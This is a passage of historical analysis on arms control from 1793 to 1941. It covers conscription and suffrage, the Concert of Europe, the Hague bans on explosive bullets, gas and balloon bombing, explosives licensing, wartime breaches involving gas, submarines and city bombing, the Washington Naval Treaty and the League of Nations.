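Governments that wanted big armies may also have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect of railways on army size. However, the paper reports that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways, and that state-owned networks generally grew more slowly. Much of the increase in army size also comes from the two world wars, but the link with railways mostly holds without them. Population growth, which HistoryNet gives as another cause, cannot fully explain the increase because the share of people in uniform doubled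 too. Nationalism probably mattered, but later than 1793. Literacy, which the paper uses as a proxy for nationalism, went with larger armies only where there were plenty of railways.

### Conscription and the vote

Governments that needed every man to fight may have had to give every man a vote. Onorato and colleagues count conscription as universal only once the rich had lost their legal ways to avoid it, and their dates can be compared with the year when all or nearly all men could vote in national elections.

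| Country | Universal conscription | Near-universal male vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 (briefly 1793–94) | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

The gap between conscription and broad male suffrage was two years in Britain and more than fifty in Germany and Japan. In France, men got the vote first. The United States also gave most white men the vote long before the draft of 1917, but southern states kept black men from voting even after it.

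Some countries tied the vote directly to military service, treating it as something soldiers had earned. Italy's 1912 law let illiterate men vote before the age of 30 if they had done military service. The British law of 1918 gave servicemen the vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and took it away from most conscientious objectors for five years.

But rulers could reward service in other ways. Alesina, Reich and Riboni (2017) argue in *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* that elites who needed conscripts offered public services, took less for themselves and tried to make their populations more alike. In Onorato and colleagues' figures, the share of people in uniform was about 1.3 percentage points higher in democracies, but this could easily mean that voters were more willing to serve. Conscription probably brought the vote forward in a few countries, above all in 1918, but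 it was neither necessary nor sufficient for extending the vote.

Voters did not always control the army. German men elected the Reichstag, the national parliament, but from 1874 it approved the army's size for seven years at a time, and later for five. The emperor appointed the chancellor and commanded the army.

### What the checks could not stop

The British and American checks contained the danger of military rule at home, which was their designers' main aim. No British king after 1689 and no American president used an army to rule without the legislature.

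Parliaments and constitutions did much less to restrain war abroad. Parliament voted the money for more than twenty years of war with France between 1793 and 1815. In August 1914 the British cabinet used the king's old power to declare war, without a parliamentary vote on the declaration, and two days later the House of Commons granted £100 million. The Reichstag approved war loans with no votes against. In April 1917 Congress followed the Constitution and declared war on Germany by 82 votes to 6 in the Senate and 373 to 50 in the House. About nine million soldiers died in the First World War, and the legislatures of nearly every country involved had agreed to pay for it. A legislature can refuse a war only if its members oppose it, and in 1914 most members believed that their country was defending itself.

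### The Concert of Europe

In November 1815, after Napoleon's final defeat, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly to discuss keeping the peace in Europe, and France joined them in 1818. This arrangement, which became known as the Concert of Europe, was the first standing one of its kind among the great powers. It had no court, staff or army. Its main rule was that no power should change the borders of 1815 without consulting the others.

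The Concert worked fairly well for a generation. When the Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king in 1830, France and its rivals could easily have gone to war over the country. Their ambassadors met in London instead, and in 1839 the powers guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality. The great powers did not fight one another between 1815 and 1854.

It is hard to say how much of this peace was due to the Concert. The powers were exhausted and deep in debt after 1815, and their rulers feared that another war would bring revolution. Onorato and colleagues count the great powers as at war in 60 per cent of their years in the eighteenth century, 25 per cent in the nineteenth and 23 per cent in the twentieth. The share stayed low after the Concert ended, so other causes must have contributed too.

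The Concert did not limit weapons. In 1816 Tsar Alexander I suggested that the powers reduce their armies together, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, answered that nobody could settle fair proportions for states with such different frontiers and resources. A year later Britain did agree with the United States to keep only a few small warships on the Great Lakes, where neither side wanted a naval race.

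The Concert's members disagreed from early on about its purpose. Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to suppress revolutions, and Britain refused to help them police other countries' governments, so the regular congresses ended after 1822, though ambassadors still met during crises. The Crimean War of 1854–56 did more damage to the Concert, because Austria sided against Russia and the two stopped protecting the 1815 settlement together. Nationalists in Italy and Germany could not create the countries they wanted without changing its borders, and four wars between 1859 and 1871 redrew them. From 1879 the powers also formed permanent alliances, which made it harder for any of them to judge a dispute on its merits.

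Railways and conscription also made delay more dangerous. During the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, ambassadors in London spent about eight months keeping the great powers out of the fighting. On 26 July 1914, three days after Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed another conference, which Germany rejected. The German war plan depended on beating France before Russia could bring up its army by train, so once Russia mobilised, the German generals thought that every day of talking helped their enemies. By 4 August all five members of the Concert were at war.

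## The first bans on weapons and the control of explosives, 1863–1914

The Concert of Europe produced no rules on weapons, and armies still relied mostly on custom to decide what they could do to enemy soldiers and civilians. Governments began to write those customs down in the 1860s. In April 1863, during the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln issued the Union army a code written by Francis Lieber, a professor and veteran of the Napoleonic Wars. The Lieber Code forbade torture, the killing of wounded enemies and the murder or enslavement of civilians, and asked commanders to warn of bombardments where they could. As Scharre and Lamberth note, the only weapon it banned was poison. The code applied only to Union troops, and it allowed them to starve civilians if that would end the war sooner.

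The first treaty followed in August 1864. Henri Dunant, a Swiss businessman, had seen thousands of wounded men lying untended after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for better care. In the Geneva Convention, twelve European states agreed to care for the wounded of both sides and to spare hospitals and medical staff. Both the code and the convention protected people who could no longer fight, but neither did much to limit weapons.

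### The explosive bullet

Hunters had used exploding bullets on big game since the 1820s. A British officer, John Jacob, made a military version to blow up ammunition wagons from more than 1,000 yards away, and had perfected it by the Indian Mutiny of 1857, according to the American Society of Arms Collectors (2022). Russia introduced one for the same purpose in 1863. In 1867 Russian designers changed the bullet so that it would explode on hitting something soft, such as a man or a horse. Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Switzerland were also developing explosive bullets, and any army could have adopted them cheaply because ordinary rifles could fire them.

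The Russian army at first gave each soldier only ten explosive bullets and restricted their use, but it doubted that men would obey in the heat of battle. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian government wanted neither to use the bullet nor to let another country benefit from it. In May 1868 Tsar Alexander II proposed a ban.

Prussia asked for the talks to cover other weapons, possibly to wreck them. Britain, with its small army and strong industry, expected to lose more than its rivals from any general limit on military invention, so it agreed to attend only if the conference kept to explosive bullets. Russia wanted to keep using explosive bullets against wagons, but this meant trusting soldiers to choose their targets, so the delegates banned them altogether. They applied the ban to projectiles under 400 grammes to separate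 bullets from artillery shells.

The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* banned any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried "fulminating or inflammable substances". The parties reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war was to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which needlessly increased the suffering of disabled men went beyond it. They also promised to discuss future inventions as these appeared. But the ban applied only in wars between the parties, and lapsed if an outside state joined in. Britain and Russia wanted this condition, which left them free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

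Governments agreed to the ban quickly, five years after the Russian bullet appeared, about eleven years after Jacob's, and one year after the version that exploded in flesh. An ordinary bullet already put a man out of action, so the explosive one added a lot of pain but little fighting power. Russia already had the weapon, so it was offering to give up something of its own. Only a handful of armies mattered, and nearly all the European powers took part in the talks.

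The ban is also weak evidence of restraint, since the parties gave up little more than an easier way to destroy wagons. Armies later adopted tracer and explosive rounds well under 400 grammes for other purposes. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that armies have still kept to the spirit of the declaration, because they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a body.

When another conference met in Brussels in 1874, Sweden proposed banning soft lead bullets too, because they spread when they hit flesh. The Prussian delegate objected that most continental armies used them and that replacing them would cost too much. The proposal failed, and governments never ratified the text that the conference produced.

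### Ivan Bloch's forecast

In 1898 Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune in railways, published a six-volume study in Russian of what a war between the great powers would be like. New magazine rifles and smokeless powder let a man in a trench fire quickly and accurately at long range without smoke giving him away. Bloch argued that attackers would need far greater numbers and would still lose most of their men, so both sides would dig in. He expected a long deadlock between armies of millions that their governments could not feed or pay for, followed by famine, bankruptcy and revolution. He thought no government could gain anything from such a war and that governments should take their disputes to arbitration instead.

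Bloch met Tsar Nicholas II, and some historians think his book helped persuade the Tsar to call the 1899 peace conference. Bloch lobbied the delegates there, and in 1901 he presented his argument to British officers in London, who mostly replied that brave and well-led troops could still capture a trench. Many continental generals agreed with him that a long war would be ruinous, but concluded that they had to attack at once and win quickly. He correctly predicted trench warfare and revolution in Russia, but he was wrong about how soon states would run out of money and food, because they kept the First World War going for more than four years.

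### The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907

In August 1898 the Russian government proposed a conference to halt the growth of armaments, as the introduction to White's *The First Hague Conference* recounts. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, points out that Russia wanted only to stop further increases, though much of the public expected disarmament. One reason was that Russia could hardly afford to match the quick-firing artillery that Germany and Austria-Hungary had just bought. The war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, first suggested a private deal with Austria-Hungary to put off the expense.

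Delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague in May 1899, where Russia proposed freezing the size of their armies and military budgets for five years. The Spectator reported that the German military delegate attacked the idea as needless, denying that armaments were crushing anyone and pointing to Germany's prosperity. He also argued that troop numbers were a poor measure of strength, since Russia could keep its army the same size and build more railways to the frontier. The Spectator also reported that the proposal was understood to be dead.

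British officials had made a similar objection before the conference, saying that no measure of armaments would satisfy every state and that enforcing a limit would take an international police force. These difficulties were real, but they also suited Britain, which had the strongest navy. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, chose delegates whom he expected to oppose disarmament. Russia, which was falling behind, was the only great power keen on a freeze.

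In 1907 a new British government did want to discuss limits on armaments, but this time Russian officials were hostile. *The Hague Conference* (New Zealand Herald, 1907) reported that newspapers in St Petersburg argued nobody could limit armaments while Germany behaved as it did. The second Hague conference only asked governments to study the question further. *Limiting Armaments*, a press report, said that the German chancellor told the Reichstag in 1911 that Germany had studied it and found no suitable formula.

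The conference of 1899 did manage three narrow bans.

| What the parties gave up | Main gap | Great powers bound in August 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature" | Five-year limit, then a renewal that most great powers refused | Britain and the United States |
| "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" | Gas released without a projectile, or from a shell that also did something else | All except the United States |
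| "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body" | Colonial wars | All except the United States |

All three applied only between parties and lapsed if an outsider joined the war, as at St Petersburg.

The delegates agreed to the balloon ban for five years because they did not know what flying machines would be able to do. Some expected that bombing from steerable balloons would soon be accurate enough to be acceptable. The head of British military intelligence, Sir John Ardagh, argued that accurate bombing might even save lives by making besieged cities surrender sooner. The ban expired in September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify its renewal in 1907, so it could not restrain Britain in a war with Germany. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*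 attributes the great powers' new caution to the progress in aviation. Italy had not signed the renewal, and in November 1911 an Italian airman dropped bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. The 1907 delegates also extended the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by whatever means", without settling when a town counted as undefended.

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* caused little argument because nobody yet had gas shells. But the American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to support it, arguing that nobody could yet show that such a weapon was inhumane. The declaration covers only projectiles, and the German army used that wording as its defence when it released chlorine from cylinders in 1915.

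The expanding bullet caused the most heated debate because only Britain was using it. Finabel (2026) notes that soft lead bullets had always tended to spread on impact, so the new bullets were in one sense a return to old practice. But by the 1890s most armies had moved to small, hard-cased bullets. British soldiers on the Indian frontier complained that these did not stop a charging enemy, so the army introduced a bullet with a bare lead tip, known as the dumdum after the Indian arsenal that made it. Its use in Sudan in 1898 caused a public outcry.

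At The Hague, Ardagh argued that the bullet was necessary against what he called savages, who he said kept coming after a wound that would stop a European. This can't have been his whole reason, because the ban would not have applied to colonial wars, and Britain could have signed it and gone on using the bullets in India. Ardagh's papers show that the army also doubted whether its ordinary bullet was good enough for a European war. Britain and the United States voted against the ban. The Americans preferred a general rule against any bullet that caused needless injury, because they thought armies could easily design around a precise description. Other delegates answered that governments would quarrel endlessly over a vague rule.

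Britain reversed its position and joined the declarations against gas and expanding bullets in August 1907 (recorded for gas in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*). Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, know of alleged violations of the bullet ban but no proven ones.

### Dynamite

The Hague rules governed how armies could use weapons in war. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that before 1945 there was no wide recognition of a need to control the spread of dangerous technologies in peacetime. Some international agreements were exceptions, such as the Brussels Act of 1890, in which colonial powers restricted the sale of modern rifles in much of Africa. Governments were also already deciding who could make, store and buy explosives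 within their own borders.

Governments had to control explosives because of Alfred Nobel. Nitroglycerine, which an Italian chemist discovered in the 1840s, was far more destructive than gunpowder but could explode when dropped. Nobel found that soaking it into a porous earth made it safe to handle, and that it then needed a detonator to explode. He patented this as dynamite in 1867. Miners and railway builders were the main customers, but dynamite also let a bomber carry a dangerous charge in a bag. In December 1867, when Irish revolutionaries known as Fenians tried to blow a hole in the wall of Clerkenwell prison in London with gunpowder, they needed a large barrel of it, and the explosion killed twelve people living nearby.

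British lawmakers were at first concerned with accidents. After several disasters, Parliament restricted nitroglycerine, including dynamite, in 1869. In October 1874 a barge carrying gunpowder blew up on the canal beside Regent's Park, killing its crew and wrecking a bridge. The Explosives Act of 1875 put all explosives under one system. Makers needed a licence for each factory, dealers could store explosives only in approved places, and government inspectors could enter and take samples.

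The Fenians began a bombing campaign in British cities in 1881. In the spring of 1883 they bombed a government office in Whitehall, and police in Birmingham found a nitroglycerine workshop behind a paint shop, reportedly after a supplier became suspicious about how much glycerine the owner was buying. A few days later, on 9 April, the Home Secretary introduced the Explosive Substances Bill, and both Houses of Parliament passed it the same day. Under the Act, anybody caught with explosives in suspicious circumstances had to show a lawful purpose or face up to 14 years in prison. The Act, which is still in force, thus reversed the usual burden of proof.

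The bombings continued for almost two years, partly because Fenians smuggled dynamite from the United States, where it was easy to buy. In January 1885 they damaged the Tower of London and the chamber of the House of Commons. Arrests, informers and disputes among the Fenians' American backers then ended the campaign. The bombs injured many people but killed very few besides some of the bombers.

Other countries had worse attacks. In 1881 Russian revolutionaries killed Alexander II, who had proposed the ban on explosive bullets, with a hand-thrown bomb. An anarchist bomb killed about twenty people in a Barcelona opera house in 1893. After an anarchist stabbed the Empress of Austria to death in 1898, Italy invited governments to a conference in Rome, and 21 attended. They agreed to watch anarchists, share information about them, and stop treating attacks on heads of state as political crimes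 exempt from extradition. Britain did not sign, because it would not change its laws on political refugees, and few of the others passed the laws they had promised. Police forces did exchange more descriptions and photographs afterwards.

Licensing worked best against accidents. British inspectors reported fewer deaths in explosives factories after 1875, although the industry was growing. Its effect on bombers is harder to judge. Historians put the deaths from anarchist attacks outside Russia between 1880 and 1914 in the low hundreds, which is very few given that industry used thousands of tons of explosives. But many bombs failed, and many anarchists preferred to attack a particular ruler, often with a knife or pistol. In Russia, revolutionaries killed or wounded thousands of people after 1900 despite an active secret police, so policing did little where large numbers of people hated the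 government. Licensing laws also could not stop a state's own officers from supplying weapons, as Serbian officers did when they gave bombs and pistols to the assassins of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who was killed in Sarajevo in June 1914.

### The rules in force in 1914

Lawmakers had been quick to make the first rules. These came five to eleven years after explosive bullets, about three years after the dumdum and, in Britain, two years after dynamite. The declaration on gas came before the weapon. The first rule on bombing from the air took fifty years if counted from the balloons that the Austrian army sent over Venice in 1849, but it came twelve years before the first bomb from an aeroplane.

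Few of these rules had become effective, in the sense that people or states obeyed them even when that meant giving something up. British explosives law had, since manufacturers were paying for licences and safer buildings within about eight years of Nobel's patent, and courts could punish those who did not. The bullet ban arguably had too, because Britain gave up a weapon that its officers still wanted. The balloon ban had failed before 1914.

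Explosive bullets, dumdums and dynamite did little harm by the standards of war before they were banned or controlled. But no rules specifically covered the magazine rifle, the machine gun or quick-firing artillery. Russia called the 1899 Hague conference largely because of the new artillery, but the delegates banned three things that hardly any army relied on.

By 1914 there was little evidence of how the rules would hold under stress. Britain's explosives law had survived the Fenian bombing campaign, but no great power had yet fought a war in which it badly needed what the Hague declarations forbade. The delegates to the 1907 Hague conference had recommended a third peace conference for about 1915, and governments were still preparing for it when the war began.

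## Gas, submarines, bombers and the outlawing of war, 1914–1945

The First World War tested the Hague rules within weeks. In 1914 governments had some rule for each of three weapons, gas, submarines and bombers, and they broke all three rules during the war. Between the wars they wrote or drafted a new rule for each, but only the one against gas held between the great powers in the Second World War.

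### Poison gas

The Hague declaration on gas bound all the European great powers when war broke out. In August 1914 French troops threw tear-gas grenades, which did nothing in the open air. In October the German army fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle, again without effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, where the chemical turned to liquid in the cold. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that Germany persisted partly because it feared France would find a useful gas first.

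The first successful gas attack took place near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand, and the wind carried 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 men, and many others fled. The Germans did little to exploit the gap in the lines, partly because they did not want to walk into the gas themselves.

Britain and France protested that this broke the Hague declaration. Germany replied that it had used cylinders, not projectiles, which was true of Ypres but left out the shells it had fired in the previous months. It had a loophole for the October shells too, because they also held shrapnel and the declaration banned only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas. Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos in September, and some of it blew back over British troops. Both sides then moved to gas shells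 and stopped pretending to obey the declaration. By 1918 they had used 21 toxic agents and 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, because soldiers soon had masks.

After the war the victors forbade Germany to make or own gas, but their military advisers opposed a general ban. Officers advising the new League of Nations concluded in 1920 that gas was cruel, but no crueller than other common methods if armies used it only on soldiers (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Experts at a conference in Washington in 1921–22 thought it impossible to restrict production, because factories needed many of the same chemicals in peacetime. The American delegates, under pressure from public opinion, overruled them. The five main victors signed a treaty banning the use of gas, but France refused to ratify it because of its rules on submarines.

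In 1925 the United States tried again at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva and proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them without gas while their stronger neighbours kept making it. The delegates agreed to ban the use of gas instead, and Poland persuaded them to add bacteriological weapons.

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, left states free to make and store gas, and bound them only "as between themselves". Many governments added that it would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas first. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975, according to ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925* (1925), and Japan had not ratified when war began.

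Italy was the first party to break the Protocol on a large scale. Ethiopia joined in October 1935, as Italian troops were invading. From December Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villages, and Italy called this a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Japan used gas in China from 1937. Historians working from Japanese army records have documented hundreds of attacks, though Scharre and Lamberth call the amounts small.

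In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but used almost none in battle. Generals had hoped in 1915 that gas would break the deadlock, but by 1939 they knew that it killed few soldiers who had masks and hindered their own advance. Each side also expected the other to retaliate with gas, which bombers could now drop on cities full of unprotected people. Britain planned to gas captured ports if Germany invaded. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his staff to consider using gas on German cities, and they advised against it, largely because Germany would retaliate. Only Germany had nerve agents, but its chemists thought the Allies probably had them too.

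Ratification of the Protocol is a poor guide to whether a country used gas. Italy had ratified it and used gas on another party. Japan had not ratified it, and used gas on the Chinese but not on the Americans, who had not ratified it either. The victim's ability to retaliate is a much better guide. The German government held back from using gas on the battlefield but murdered millions of Jews and other prisoners, many of them in gas chambers.

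So fear of reprisal was probably the main restraint on the use of gas. The Protocol helped by giving every government the same simple rule. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies who are barely speaking can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, but cannot resolve the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom.

### Submarines

Under the law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship, and could sink it only after getting the crew to safety. Lawyers had developed these rules for surface ships, which had room for prisoners and enough sailors to crew a captured vessel. A submarine had neither, and it relied on hiding because even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it once it surfaced.

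German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at first. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, and in February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. Britain had been arming its merchant ships since 1913. Churchill, then navy minister, told Parliament that the guns were for fighting other armed merchant ships, but captains had instructions to treat any approaching submarine as hostile.

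In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany restrained its submarines, on and off, for more than a year. In January 1917 it decided to resume sinking ships without warning, hoping to break the stalemate. The decision helped bring the United States into the war in April.

At the Washington conference Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and others replied that the problem was how navies used them. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930 the naval powers repeated the old rule that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted only if the weather and the distance to land made them safe. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. In 1936, when the rest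 of the treaty was about to expire, governments restated the rule in a separate protocol, which Germany also joined.

Submarine crews had been unable to obey this rule in 1915, and by 1939 radio had made it even harder. A merchant ship that reported a submarine's position was in effect scouting for the British navy. Hitler ordered his captains to follow the rules on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. That evening one of them sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, and killed more than 100 people. Britain armed its merchant ships again. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that sailed without lights near Britain or used their radios when stopped, and it later dropped most of the remaining limits. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor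 in 1941.

In 1946 the Nuremberg judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol. They did not base his sentence on these breaches, because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way. The rule had twice delayed unrestricted attacks, but both times navies stopped obeying it once doing so put their submarines in serious danger.

### Bombing cities

The 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns lasted about as long as the ban on gas. In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities. Germany made 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, killing about 1,400 people. Far more British soldiers died, some 700,000, but the raids made a deep impression. The Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that in the next war bombers would panic civilians into forcing their governments to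 surrender. Hugh Trenchard, head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect.

In the winter of 1922–23 a commission of lawyers met at The Hague to draft rules for air warfare, as the Washington conference had asked. They proposed to ban bombing meant to terrorise civilians and to allow attacks only on military targets. Crews would have to spare any target they could not hit without indiscriminately bombing civilians. But near the fighting on land, they could bomb a town if enough troops were there to justify the danger to civilians.

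Governments never adopted these rules. Factories, ports and railway stations are mostly in cities, and bombs of the time were very inaccurate, so obeying them would have meant giving up most long-range bombing. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, delegates discussed abolishing bombing altogether, but Britain wanted to keep it for policing remote parts of its empire. In 1938, after German and Italian aircraft had bombed Spanish towns and Japanese aircraft had bombed Chinese ones, the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians.

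When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked all sides not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, arguing that the Hague rule did not protect the city because it was defended. Poland could do little in return and made only one raid on Germany.

For the first eight months of the war, Britain and Germany limited their bombing of each other. Hitler would not let his air force attack even British warships until Britain had attacked German ones, and Britain avoided targets on land. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, which Allied newspapers reported as 30,000, and Britain began bombing oil plants, railways and factories inside Germany. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, still told his crews to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths. On the night of 24 August several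 German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler publicly threatened to wipe out British cities, and in September Germany began the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against London and other cities.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse of restraint on bombing cities to accident, miscalculation and anger. This is right about August 1940, but British bombers had already been hitting German towns for three months because they could not aim well enough to do anything else. A British study of photographs in 1941 found that only about one in three crews who claimed to have hit their target had bombed within five miles of it. In February 1942 the British air staff deliberately made the morale of German industrial workers the main target.

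German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain. Allied bombing killed an estimated 350,000 to 600,000 German civilians. American fire-bombs probably killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. Bombing killed several times as many civilians as the total number of people killed by gas in the First World War, though gas had the worse reputation.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that soldiers have generally obeyed total bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some cases. Gas could stay in depots, whereas aircraft and submarines fought every day, and a tired crew could break a rule by mistake. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other nearly always did so in response.

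The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who compared the same three weapons in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), thought the armed services' own preferences mattered more. The Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing, German submariners had built their force around sinking merchant ships, and armies on both sides disliked gas. These explanations are compatible, and the legal text plays a fairly small part in all of them.

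### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments had more success limiting what navies could own in peacetime. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building large battleships that their taxpayers did not want to pay for. Japan planned to have eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, none more than eight years old. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an American article from 1922, argued that Japan had to attend the Washington conference partly because its naval spending was causing dangerous strain at home.

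The resulting treaty, which the five powers signed on 6 February 1922, capped the total weight of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers.

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Battleship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
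| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

Writers often give the last two ratios as 1.75 because they round the American figure to 500,000 tons. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Britain, the United States and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack one another.

The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in one of a few well-known shipyards, and foreign naval officers could count the ships. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name every battleship each navy could keep. It also sets out what the owner of a ship due for scrapping had to remove or destroy, including the guns, ammunition and range-finders. An owner had six months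 to make most such ships useless for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

Weight was much harder to check than numbers. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well over the limit of 10,000 tons and concealed it.

The navies gave up ships they wanted. Japan insisted on keeping the new battleship *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for, according to Naval Gazing (2018), and the others agreed only after the Japanese scrapped more old ships and the Americans and British got extra new ones. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the total for scrapping at more than 1.6 million tons. The savings are uncertain because nobody knows how many of the planned ships legislatures would have funded. American naval spending fell by about half between 1921 and 1923, but some of that was ordinary demobilisation.

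The treaty also redirected naval competition. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that arms limits usually push rivals into whatever the limits leave out, and navies did start competing in cruisers. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, explain that the treaty also encouraged navies to develop aircraft carriers. Navies had unused carrier tonnage and half-built battleships that they could not finish, so the United States and Japan turned some of these battleships into carriers, the type of ship that later decided the war in the Pacific.

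At a conference in Geneva in 1927 the powers failed to extend the limits to smaller ships, and relations between Britain and the United States were very poor for a time (Hall 1982). In London in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and all five powers put off building replacement battleships until the end of 1936.

Officers in the Japanese navy thought the ratios humiliating and argued that the civilian government had no right to overrule the naval staff. In November 1930, after Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had pushed the London treaty through, a nationalist shot him, and he died of his wounds the next year. By then elected politicians were losing control of the armed forces. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more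 than 60,000 tons.

The limits came 16 years after Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first modern battleship, and lasted a little over 14 years. The main naval powers obeyed them for most of that time, even though doing so required real sacrifices. But these countries were at peace and did not expect to fight one another soon when they accepted the limits, which ended once the Japanese military expected a war.

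### The League of Nations

The League of Nations, which the victors founded in 1920, was the first permanent organisation created to prevent war. Its members promised to respect one another's territory, to submit disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to cut off trade with any member that broke these promises by going to war. The Council, made up of great powers and elected smaller states, had to decide unanimously, so any state with a seat could block a decision. An Assembly of all members met once a year, and about 700 international civil servants did the daily work.

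Zanders describes several weaknesses that the League of Nations had from the start. The US Senate rejected the peace treaty, so the United States never joined. Germany was outside until 1926 and the Soviet Union until 1934. France and Belgium feared a German recovery and would not disarm without promises of help, while Britain, protected by the sea, worried more about its colonies. The great powers disliked any automatic duty to fight for another country.

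The League could settle quarrels between small states but could not restrain a great power. When Greek troops entered Bulgaria in October 1925, the Council ordered them out, and they left within days. Japan seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931. The League sent a commission, which took about a year to report, and Japan left the League after the Assembly accepted the commission's findings. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League voted for economic sanctions within weeks, but left out oil. Britain and France did not want to drive Mussolini towards Hitler, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The League dropped the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won.

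In the Ethiopian case, League members correctly identified the aggressor fairly quickly, but those strong enough to act did not think Ethiopia was worth a war. The Holy Roman Empire's public peace of 1495 had similarly depended on princes who enforced it when it suited them.

The League also failed to reduce armaments. Its disarmament conference opened in February 1932 after years of preparation, the year before Hitler took power. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference faded away the following year.

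### The Kellogg-Briand Pact and the decline of conquest

In Paris in August 1928, fifteen states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, named after the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, and the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand. They renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. Sixty-three states eventually joined. The pact had no court and no penalties, and Kellogg made clear that each country would decide for itself when it was acting in self-defence. By the end of 1941 all of the original signatories except Ireland were at war.

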